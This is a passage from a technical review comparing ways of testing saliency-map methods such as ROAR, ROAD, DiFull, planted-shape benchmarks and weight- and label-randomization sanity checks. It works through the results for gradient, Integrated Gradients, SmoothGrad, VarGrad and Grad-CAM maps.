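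| Ranking | Top-ranked 10% kept | Bottom-ranked 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Vanilla gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| IG | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad of gradient | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradient | 55.32 | 12.40 |

For the signed maps, the two ends of the ranking are almost equally useful, and both are much more useful than a random tenth of the image. We would expect this in photographs, where the sign of a derivative often has little to do with a pixel's importance. SmoothGrad has the best result in this table when the top-ranked pixels are kept, but the worst when they are removed. Hooker and colleagues considered the experiment that keeps pixels a poor way to distinguish methods, because the accuracies fell in a narrow range. At this level on Birdsnap, however, accuracies ranged from 47.76 to 65.36 percent across the saliency methods.

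Squaring a single map discards the sign without any averaging. When Hooker and colleagues tried this, each base method did slightly better than random. The largest gain they report is 8.43 points, for Guided Backpropagation at 90 percent removal. On ImageNet, accuracy with the vanilla gradient therefore falls from 66.75 percent to slightly below the random baseline of 63.53 when the map is squared, and to 11.09 when squared maps are averaged over noisy copies. Discarding the sign accounts for only a small part of the fall to 11.09, and averaging the squares accounts for the rest.

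It is still unclear how the sign affects SmoothGrad. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues usually displayed the absolute values of the averaged gradients, but Hooker and colleagues report no results for pixels ranked by those values. They found that the signed SmoothGrad ranking fails, which does not establish that averaging signed gradients destroys information.

The number of samples also matters. ROAR averaged over 15 noisy copies, while Smilkov and colleagues still saw the maps change up to about 50 copies. The sampling error is 1.8 times as large with 15 copies as with 50. In the ripple function, whose average slope is 1, the mean of 15 slopes has a standard error of about 0.9, so the estimate will sometimes have the wrong sign. An average of squares or a variance can also be inaccurate with 15 copies, but it can't be negative, so it will still tend to separate pixels with large gradients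 from pixels with small ones.

SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad, and VarGrad alone does about as well, so the mean gradient adds little to the ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that for many images the mean was much smaller than the mean square. They also saw that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image, but they left the explanation to future work. Part of the reason may be that neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network can learn to fill in isolated holes from their surroundings, though not a whole missing object. If so, maps score better on ROAR for being compact as well as for being accurate.

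### Redundant pixels and a second network

The most obvious objection to ROAR is that it trains a new network, while the map explains the old one. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either those pixels weren't useful to the network or other pixels carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues expect to detect this redundancy by removing more and more pixels, since accuracy should drop sharply once none of the remaining pixels carry the information.

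This reply is only partly convincing. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a map that highlights only the snow is completely faithful. But when ROAR removes the snow, the new network can learn to recognise the animals, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map scores badly. A map that highlights both the snow and the animals scores better, although the original network ignored the animals. Removing more pixels would reveal that the information was redundant, but the less faithful map would still rank higher.

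The same difficulty is present in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Each example had 16 features, and only four of them contained any signal about the label z > 0:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The vectors a and d are fixed, and only the first four entries of a are nonzero. The noise η is common to all the features, while ε is separate noise in each one. Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75 percent of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

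The ROAR paper takes this result as evidence that retraining corrects an error, which is true if the test is meant to measure information about the label. But a least-squares model will generally give weight to the 12 uninformative features, because they help it estimate the common noise and subtract it, so removing them harms that model. The deletion test without retraining therefore correctly shows that the model depends on these features, while ROAR correctly shows that a retrained model can do without them. Because faithfulness is a property of a map of one particular network, the test without retraining comes closer to measuring it.

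Retraining also fails for some kinds of model. Hooker and colleagues warn against using ROAR with a decision stump, which uses only a few features, unless the importance scores are recomputed after each round of training.

### Class information in the shape of the hole

Removing pixels can also add information. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a good map highlights the object. After ROAR paints the object grey, the new network can classify the image by the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

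Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and Z the image after the missing pixels have received their new values. Then

I(Z; C) = I(Z; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | Z)

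The left-hand side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the removed region. The third is the information that the mask would add for someone who had already seen Z. If the missing pixels all have one recognisable colour, anyone can read M from Z, so the third term is zero and the left-hand side includes all the information in the shape.

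Rong and colleagues measured this leak by training a network to predict the class of CIFAR-10 photographs from the masks of their saliency maps alone, without pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad of IG, accuracy reached almost 80 percent, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. A second small network could identify almost without error which pixels had been replaced with the fixed colour, so the information was easy to use.

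This leak can only raise the accuracy after retraining with a fixed colour. It may therefore explain why SmoothGrad, whose masks leak so much information, seemed worse than random, but not why VarGrad of Guided Backpropagation left only 5.20 percent accuracy on Birdsnap. Those maps did remove nearly all the information that a new network could have used, and their masks leaked too little to make up for the loss.

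### ROAD, and whether the ranking survives

Rong and colleagues' own test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. When neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages. The results look enough like photographs that ROAD tests the original network on them without retraining. Testing one saliency method this way took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR on the same computer.

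They compared IG and Guided Backpropagation, each alone and with the three kinds of averaging, by removing pixels in two orders. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important pixels are removed first and stay high when the least important are removed first. On CIFAR-10 with retraining, the IG-based methods ranked as follows, from best to worst:

| Filling | Most important removed first | Least important removed first |
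|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | IG, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Neighbours | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

ROAR's ranking does not hold here. With the fixed colour, SmoothGrad is last in one order and first in the other, much as in the Birdsnap figures. With the new filling, it is first in both, and VarGrad is last. The leak can't fully explain the difference from ROAR, because plain IG already beats VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared on CIFAR-10 with ROAR's own filling. The change from large photographs and a ResNet-50 to tiny ones and a ResNet-18 must also matter. The effect of the averaging variants also depends on the base method. In ROAD's removal test, SmoothGrad-Squared of Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad of IG were among the best of the eight methods.

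Rong and colleagues repeated the experiments on Food-101, where their remedy worked less well. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the rankings of all eight methods in the two removal orders.

| Dataset | Fixed colour, retrained | Neighbours, retrained | Fixed colour, not retrained | Neighbours, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Food-101 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

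The last column shows ROAD. On Food-101, its two removal orders don't agree at all, and agreement is worse with the new filling than with the fixed colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be better at finding unimportant pixels than important ones. That is reasonable, but it still leaves two rankings and no way to choose between them.

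The evidence for leaving out the retraining is stronger. With the new filling, rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on Food-101 when the most important pixels were removed first. But the filled images still differ from ordinary ones. After half the pixels were removed using SmoothGrad of IG, the original CIFAR-10 network was 45.6 percent accurate, while a retrained one reached 67.5 percent. With a fixed colour, the figures were 14.7 and 75.0 percent, so the new filling reduces the original confound but does not eliminate it. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it applies only to images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes.

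### Cells that cannot affect the score

Another approach avoids removing pixels by building a case where part of the answer is certain. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, started from an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game. It joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and explains the score for one class. A map's result is the share of its positive scores that falls in the matching cell:

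L = (sum of positive scores in the cell) / (sum of positive scores in the grid)

A perfect map gets 1, and one that spreads its weight evenly over the grid gets 0.25. This test can penalize a correct map because the network takes the whole grid as input. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the network's score for the other breed, so a map that highlights both cells could be right.

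Their version, DiFull, disconnects the cells. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so no pixel in another cell can influence the score. Any credit outside the right cell must therefore be an error. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight every instance of a class whether or not the network used it. They computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG11 and ResNet-18, using photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99 percent confidence.

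| Method, at the layer where people usually apply it | Grid Pointing Game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, gradient × input, IG, Guided Backpropagation | Poor | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Very good | Worse, credits both copies of the class |
| RISE, which averages over random masks | Poor | Poor |

The gradient methods pass DiFull almost automatically, because a pixel that can't affect the score has a derivative of exactly zero at the input, everywhere along IG's path, and in every noisy copy that SmoothGrad uses. Grad-CAM fails because averaging the gradient over each feature map discards the information about which copy of the class affected the score. DiFull is therefore good for detecting methods that credit pixels with no effect on the score, but it can't rank the gradient methods. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't show whether the credit within a cell is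 in the right place.

In the Grid Pointing Game, the positive scores of the gradient methods at the input were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Rao and colleagues improved this by averaging within a single map rather than across many. They blurred an IG or gradient × input map with a Gaussian filter, so that each pixel's score became a weighted average of the scores around it. On VGG11, IG with a very wide filter (257 pixels across, on a 448 × 448 image) located the right cell better than Grad-CAM did. Its result on DiFull fell only slightly, as some credit spread across the cell borders. The improvement also held for individual images. With a 129-pixel filter, the correlation between IG's and Grad-CAM's results across grids rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

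Blurring works because neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel, like the 5 and −5 in the model x₁ + 5(x₂ − x₃), and leave the net contribution of the region. It needs no extra backward passes, but the map loses its fine detail. Whether it helps also depends on the network. On ResNet-18, it helped IG but not gradient × input. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which ResNet-18 has and VGG11 lacks, and found that adding it to VGG11 removed the benefit there too. An extended version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), compared methods on seven networks and found that IG and gradient × input steadily improve when applied at deeper layers. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the last part of the network.

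### Planted shapes

To test whether a saliency map credits the right pixels in an image, researchers need images whose relevant pixels they know. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) compares the vanilla gradient, IG and SmoothGrad on two such benchmarks. One of them, XAI-TRIS, uses images of 8 × 8 pixels in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The shape brightens its pixels in the linear task, multiplies the random background in the multiplicative task, and appears at a random position and angle in the moving task. In the XOR task, the class depends on a combination of pixels, so no pixel is informative on its own.

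The second benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, consists of realistic computer-generated scenes with several objects. Katakam trained a ResNet-18 to predict whether most of the objects were metal or rubber, and it reached 91.5 percent accuracy. Katakam counted all the objects as relevant. IG used 50 steps from an all-zero baseline, and SmoothGrad used 50 copies with noise of 0.15. All the maps had nonnegative scores, so ROAR's problem with signs does not arise.

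In the table, "peak" is how often the highest-scoring pixel is relevant. "Overlap" is the number of pixels in both the highlighted and relevant areas, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Task and measure | Random | Vanilla gradient | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, peak | 0.093 | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.579 |
| Linear, overlap | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.181 |
| Multiplicative, peak | 0.067 | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.446 |
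| Multiplicative, overlap | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.165 |
| Moving, peak | 0.052 | 0.774 | 0.973 | 0.764 |
| Moving, overlap | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.242 |
| XOR, peak | 0.048 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.326 |
| CLEVR-XAI, peak | 0.158 | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.108 |
| CLEVR-XAI, overlap | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.179 |

On the small images, the methods nearly always do better than random, so the gradient contains information about what the network uses. Which method is best depends on the task. IG is far ahead when the shape moves, but its overlap is worse than random in the multiplicative task. SmoothGrad improves on the vanilla gradient in the multiplicative and XOR tasks and is slightly worse in the linear one. On CLEVR-XAI, SmoothGrad has the best overlap of the three, but its peak lands on an object less often than chance. The table leaves out the overlap scores for XOR because several of them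 are negative, which is impossible for an overlap as defined here.

This small study by one person was mainly meant to propose another method. That method weights each image's gradient by the typical size of the gradient at each pixel over the training set, and it had the best overlap in the linear task, at 0.314. Katakam did not test SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, the methods that did best in ROAR.

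Katakam also ran deletion tests without retraining, and they missed differences that the planted shapes revealed. In the moving task, IG overlapped the shape more than twice as much as the vanilla gradient did, but both had a deletion score of 0.455. On CLEVR-XAI, the vanilla gradient, IG and random maps all scored 0.479. In the multiplicative task, the two kinds of test disagreed. IG overlapped the shape less than random maps did, but its deletion score of 0.460 was much better than their 0.547 and close to SmoothGrad's 0.454. IG may have scored well because deleting the pixels it highlighted damaged the image. It may also have correctly showed what the network used, since the shape determines the correct label but a network with imperfect accuracy may also respond to the background.

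## Randomization tests: does the map change when the model does?

An edge detector is an image filter that marks where brightness changes sharply, and it needs no training data or classifier. Adebayo and colleagues applied one to three photographs and compared the results with saliency maps from Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The edge images closely resembled some of the saliency maps, and many edges fell on parts of the object that a person would expect the network to use. Someone could easily mistake such an image for an explanation of the prediction, although it would be the same for any network.

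A plausible map is therefore not evidence that the method depends on the network at all. This dependence is a weaker requirement than accuracy, which deletion tests and planted shapes try to measure, but it is easier to check. Researchers can change the network drastically and see whether the map changes.

### Randomizing the weights and shuffling the labels

The model parameter randomization test compares a trained network's saliency map for an image with the map from the same architecture with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. Cascading randomization starts with the top layer, next to the class scores, and works down until every layer is random. Independent randomization randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others, which helps isolate the layers a map depends on. For a linear model w·x, the vanilla gradient is w, so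 changing the weights changes the map.

The data randomization test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until its predictions match more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. The network can do this only by memorizing the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The test compares this network's maps of new images with those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's map is the same whether the network was trained on true or random diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

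"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applies the weight test to Inception v3, randomizing its weights in 17 blocks. It applies both tests to two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, using MNIST digits and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST.

To compare maps, they used Spearman rank correlation with and without absolute values. For ImageNet they added SSIM and the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOG). These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not derivatives of the network, and HOG records their directions and strengths in each 16 × 16 cell. To calibrate the measures, they compared the saliency maps of 50 images with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure for the vanilla gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients (IG).

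The weight test has since become a common check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists it as a fidelity metric and describes a variant that averages the results over noisy inputs to make them steadier.

### Results by method

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
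| Gradient × input, IG | Outline stays, signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Counted as a failure overall |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, which supplies the fine detail. The maps from the two methods that failed also most resembled the edge detector's output.

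Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, then replaced all its weights with random ones. For one X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation maps made before and after the replacement were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who used such a map to check the trained network would learn nothing about it.

The results for IG and gradient × input are mixed. In the maps of a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still recognizable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The maps also remained similar as measured by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. By this measure, IG and gradient × input changed as much as the vanilla gradient, which passed the test.

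Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. In the SSIM results for Inception v3, its maps are among those that change least under randomization, along with those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse and smooth that two of them can score as similar on SSIM even when they highlight different places.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) repeated the cascading test on VGG-16 and found more methods whose maps barely change when the higher layers are randomized, including Deconvnet, PatternAttribution and one variant of LRP. In its user study, participants looked at the predictions and saliency maps of dog-breed classifiers and judged whether each classifier was ready to sell. They firmly rejected a classifier with a random top layer, mostly because its labels were wrong and rarely because of its maps. A map that passes the test can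 therefore still be little help to someone looking for this fault.

### Why the outline survives multiplication by the input

A linear model f(x) = w·x shows what multiplying by the input does. Its gradient is w everywhere, so IG gives

IG(x, x′) = (x − x′) × w

multiplied feature by feature. Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of ½, because they left a stray α inside the integral. With that factor, the scores would sum to only half the change in output and violate completeness. The error doesn't affect their argument, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

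If a linear model's weights are random, its gradient map is noise, but its integrated gradients (IG) map with a black baseline is that noise multiplied by the image. For example, the four pixels (0, 0, 1, 1) form a black background and a white stroke. Trained weights of (3, −2, 1, 4) give IG scores of (0, 0, 1, 4), and random weights of (−1, 2, −2, 1) give (0, 0, −2, 1). Both maps are zero on the background and nonzero on the stroke, so both show the stroke even though the weights are unrelated.

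Adebayo and colleagues tested this without a network by multiplying ImageNet photographs by two independent sets of random numbers and comparing the products. The photograph dominated both. They concluded that methods that multiply the gradient by the input could mostly return the input when the gradient is noisy.

This also shows a limit of their calibration. Two unrelated sets of noise become related when both are multiplied by the same photograph. For IG and gradient × input, zero similarity is therefore the wrong standard for "no dependence on the weights". A better one is the similarity between the photograph multiplied by one random gradient and the same photograph multiplied by another.

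### Edges from a random filter

Some maps show the image's edges even when the method doesn't multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to ReLUs that are on. In a uniform area, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, some ReLUs are on and others are off, so the gradient changes from pixel to pixel.

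A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let the filter be (2, −3, 2), and let a long row of pixels go from dark (0.2) to bright (0.6). In the uniform parts, the filter returns 0.2 or 0.6, so the ReLUs are on and every pixel has a gradient of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. At the last dark pixel, it returns 2(0.2) − 3(0.2) + 2(0.6) = 1, which is also positive. At the first bright pixel, it returns 2(0.2) − 3(0.6) + 2(0.6) = −0.2, so that ReLU is off and its weights drop out of the sums. The gradients across the edge are

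1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1

and the map marks the edge although nobody trained the filter. Many other filters would mark the same place with different values. A filter with only positive weights would not, because every ReLU would stay on.

Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar happens in deep networks. The vanilla gradient has this property in the one-layer network but still passes the test on Inception v3, so the example can't fully explain any method's results.

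Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input either, but it discards negative values at each ReLU on the way down. *Debugging Tests* attributes the failure of these methods to the fact that they add up mostly positive quantities, and it cites a proof that their maps converge to a fixed pattern. For example, suppose each layer turns a pair of values (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Starting from (1, 0), three layers give (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13). Starting from (0, 1), they give (1, 2), (4, 5) and (13, 14). The starting pairs had nothing in common, but after three layers their proportions are nearly the same. Randomizing the top layers changes the starting values, so it has little effect on the map. This example is simplified, because the weights in Guided Backpropagation can be negative.

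It also doesn't explain why the maps change little when all the layers are random. To explain this, Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work, which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image even when the weights are random.

### The dispute over signs and zero pixels

The original conclusions about IG were much harsher. In a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues claimed that networks with random weights produce maps that are "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks. The claim covered saliency methods in general and was based on 200 images per dataset. They conjectured that maps mostly reflect low-level features from the lower layers, which the architecture largely determines. In support, they cited a convolutional network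 with random weights whose features were good enough for a 2 percent error rate on MNIST.

In the workshop paper *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in defense of IG, which they had helped to develop. They argued that the similarity on MNIST arose because the comparison used absolute values of the scores and included pixels that IG must score as zero, whatever the network. With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black.

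A ten-pixel example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose eight pixels are black and score zero in both maps, and the other two score 1 and −2 in the trained network's map and −2 and 1 in the random network's map. If the signs are kept, the two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders, and their rank correlation is −1. If absolute values are used, the eight zeros share the bottom ranks in both maps and the correlation is 0.975, even though the maps disagree about which of the other two pixels matters more.

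For large images, we can work out the correlation of absolute values exactly. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are in random order, it is

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero, in line with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, and 0.98 when p = 0.8, close to the correlation of nearly 1 that they set out to explain. Keeping the signs of the scores removes the effect because the zeros then rank in the middle, between the positive and negative scores.

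Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test on 50 MNIST images. The signed correlation fell to zero. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply after they randomized the output layer and then levelled off at about 0.4.

The remaining 0.4 comes from the multiplication by the input. A digit's strokes have grey borders, so its nonzero pixels vary in brightness. For a pixel of brightness 0.1 to score higher than one of brightness 1, its gradient must be more than ten times as large. If the gradients are independent Gaussian numbers, this happens about 6 percent of the time, so two random networks will usually rank these two pixels the same way. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the images by random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. Maps that don't depend on the trained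 weights would therefore have a correlation of about 0.4, and the randomized network's map is no more similar to the original than that.

Sundararajan and Taly also objected to how the maps had been displayed. When they kept the signs, parts of a digit "8" flipped from positive to negative as they randomized the network. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the map's scores also approached zero, as completeness requires when the class score collapses, but scaling the picture to full brightness hides this. They concluded that the workshop paper had not shown saliency maps to be untrustworthy, and said that they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy either.

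In the full paper, Adebayo and colleagues largely accepted the point about signs. They reported the rank correlation with and without signs, acknowledged that randomization destroys the signs of IG maps, and concluded that only Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. They did not adopt the measure that leaves out zero pixels, and they still claimed that a person can't reliably tell from looking at an IG map whether the network has learned anything. Black backgrounds can't explain all of their evidence, since the junco's shape survived randomization in the map of a colour photograph.

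Both sides seem right, because the numbers in an IG map depend strongly on the weights, but the picture people usually see depends on them much less. Displaying the signs would help with digits, but less with photographs, where the sign is often uninformative.

Later authors have interpreted the mixed result in opposite ways. Sarpong and Commey's table of published evidence lists IG and gradient × input as passing both tests and the Grad-CAM family as only partly passing the weight test. Researchers who judge the maps by how they look say IG fails.

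The choice of similarity measure can cause the same confusion for maps without signs. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized all the weights of a vision transformer for medical images. The maps from its own explanation method before and after were nearly identical by cosine similarity (0.963), but the rank correlation between their patches was negative, and the overlap of the top tenth of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth, positive maps. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) rank their two patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Of the methods compared on the same network, IG changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

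### Removing the input multiplier

If the multiplication preserves the outline, omitting it should remove the outline. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared IG with a version that omits the factor x − x′, leaving only the average gradient along the line. In an Inception network, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third stage of the cascade on, while the maps with it still showed the image. The multiplier almost doubled the SSIM with the original map, but the rank correlation was close to zero either way.

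The label test on MNIST gave the same result. After the model was trained on shuffled labels, maps with the multiplier still showed the digit, while maps without it looked random. Applying SmoothGrad to IG did not change this result. Without the multiplier, however, the map is only the average gradient, which measures sensitivity along the line, and its entries no longer sum to the change in output.

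Kokhlikyan and colleagues then tried text, using BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The maps changed as soon as they randomized the top layer, with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity with the original was close to zero. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, and the score for that word or part is the sum of the IG scores of those numbers. With random gradients, the terms have random signs and largely cancel. No such sum cancels an image's brightness pattern, because each pixel's multiplier goes straight into the map. The failure on images therefore depends on how the input represents the content and how people add up the scores, not on IG alone.

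During the cascade, they also measured infidelity, the squared error when a map is used to predict changes in the output. For ordinary IG on Inception, it was 2.8 for the trained network, 0.06 after they randomized the final layer and over 12 million two stages later. They took the increase to mean that the maps had become less trustworthy, probably because the random networks were less smooth. But infidelity is in squared units of the output, so it also rises when a network's outputs get larger. Their reasoning would also imply that randomizing the final layer made the map far better, since infidelity fell to 0.06. Infidelity is therefore of little use for comparing networks unless their outputs are first put on the same scale.

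*GNN-VIEW* checks the influence of the input more directly. It compares the IG map of a trained weather model with the maps of five randomized networks, and compares both kinds of map with the input itself. A map that mostly copied the input would resemble it whether or not the network was trained. IG and gradient × input both did well, and the results for IG were stable across 50 random prediction targets and the 50 targets with the largest errors.

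Another solution keeps the multiplier but filters the map. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed that a network's gradient × input map of a handwritten 3 shows the 3 for every class, including "7" and "5". They therefore compute a map for each class and compare the classes' scores at each pixel. They keep a positive score for the predicted class only if it is the highest at that pixel, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. They set every other pixel to zero.

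With random gradients, the predicted class is as likely as any other to have the highest or lowest score at a given pixel. If there are k classes, about 2/k of the pixels keep their scores, which is 0.2 percent for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Gupta and Arora give 1/k, which counts only one of the two cases. When they randomized only the top layer of VGG-19, the competition left the map of a bird almost blank, while plain gradient × input still showed the bird. For a model trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, the competition removed the outline of the 3.

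Their evidence is example images, and the calculation suggests that random gradients would make the competition blank out almost any map on ImageNet. If so, maps pass the test mostly because of the filter, and passing doesn't establish that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the right ones. Gupta and Arora call for subtler tests, since replacing a whole layer or shuffling all the labels is such a large change.

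*Debugging Tests* includes a milder version of the label test. It trains a classifier of birds and dogs with 10 percent of the labels flipped, then compares the map of a mislabelled training image with the map of the same image from a network trained with the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested, including the vanilla gradient. A method can therefore respond to a complete shuffling of the labels and still not help find individual labelling errors.

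### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

In a linear model, averaging the vanilla gradient over noisy copies doesn't change it, so SmoothGrad returns the weight vector w and responds to new weights exactly as the gradient does. In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, like those of the vanilla gradient. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list SmoothGrad as passing both tests. Adebayo and colleagues also include VarGrad in their randomization experiments on the small networks, but their appendix covers it only in plots, and they don't say whether it passes.

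The appendix cites the theorem by Seo and colleagues that VarGrad is independent of the gradient at the input. VarGrad could still pass the weight test, because in a nonlinear network the variation of the gradient around the input also depends on the weights. The theorem implies failure only for linear models, where VarGrad is always zero.

A more practical concern is that randomization changes IG maps mainly by scrambling their signs, and VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared maps have no signs. *Debugging Tests* has relevant figures from a test that changes the training data instead of randomizing the weights. For 190 Fashion-MNIST images, the test compares maps from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST with maps from the same architecture trained on either MNIST digits or photographs of birds and dogs.

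| Method | Rank correlation, digits | SSIM, digits | Rank correlation, birds and dogs | SSIM, birds and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| IG | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| VarGrad | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

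The SmoothGrad maps, like those of the vanilla gradient, are unrelated in rank, and their SSIM is lower. The maps from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad keep part of their ranking even though the networks learned different tasks. These two averages removed the most information in ROAR, so their success there may partly come from structure that doesn't depend on what the network learned. The networks may also really be sensitive in similar places, such as along the outline of a shirt. When the second network was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the rank correlations were close to zero for both methods (−0.01 and 0.03). This fits with the shared architecture causing the similarity, but VGG-16 also differs in size and training data.

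More recently, *FedXCrop* (2026) reported that SmoothGrad partially failed a weight test on networks that recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves. The maps depended substantially on the structure of the image rather than on the learned classifier. The architecture and images differed from those used by Adebayo and colleagues, so a pass on one network does not establish that SmoothGrad is reliable on another.

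## What passing or failing a randomization test shows

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method that fails their tests is unfit for debugging a model, finding outliers in the data or explaining what the model has learned. But "the map barely changed" implies "the method ignores the model" only if three premises hold:

1. The trained network and the random one depend on different parts of the image, so a correct method would give them different maps.
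2. The similarity measure tracks the information that the two maps share.
3. Randomizing the weights changes which features the output depends on.

Critics have disputed all three. Most of them accept the underlying idea that an explanation of a network should depend on its weights.

### When two networks should have similar maps

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, first consider an image of a handwritten digit. The strokes are the only thing in the image, so a trained network should respond mainly to them, and a random network may too. If the maps from both networks highlight the digit, both maps may be correct, so their similarity is not evidence against the saliency method. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, because many show a single centred object, which the label names.

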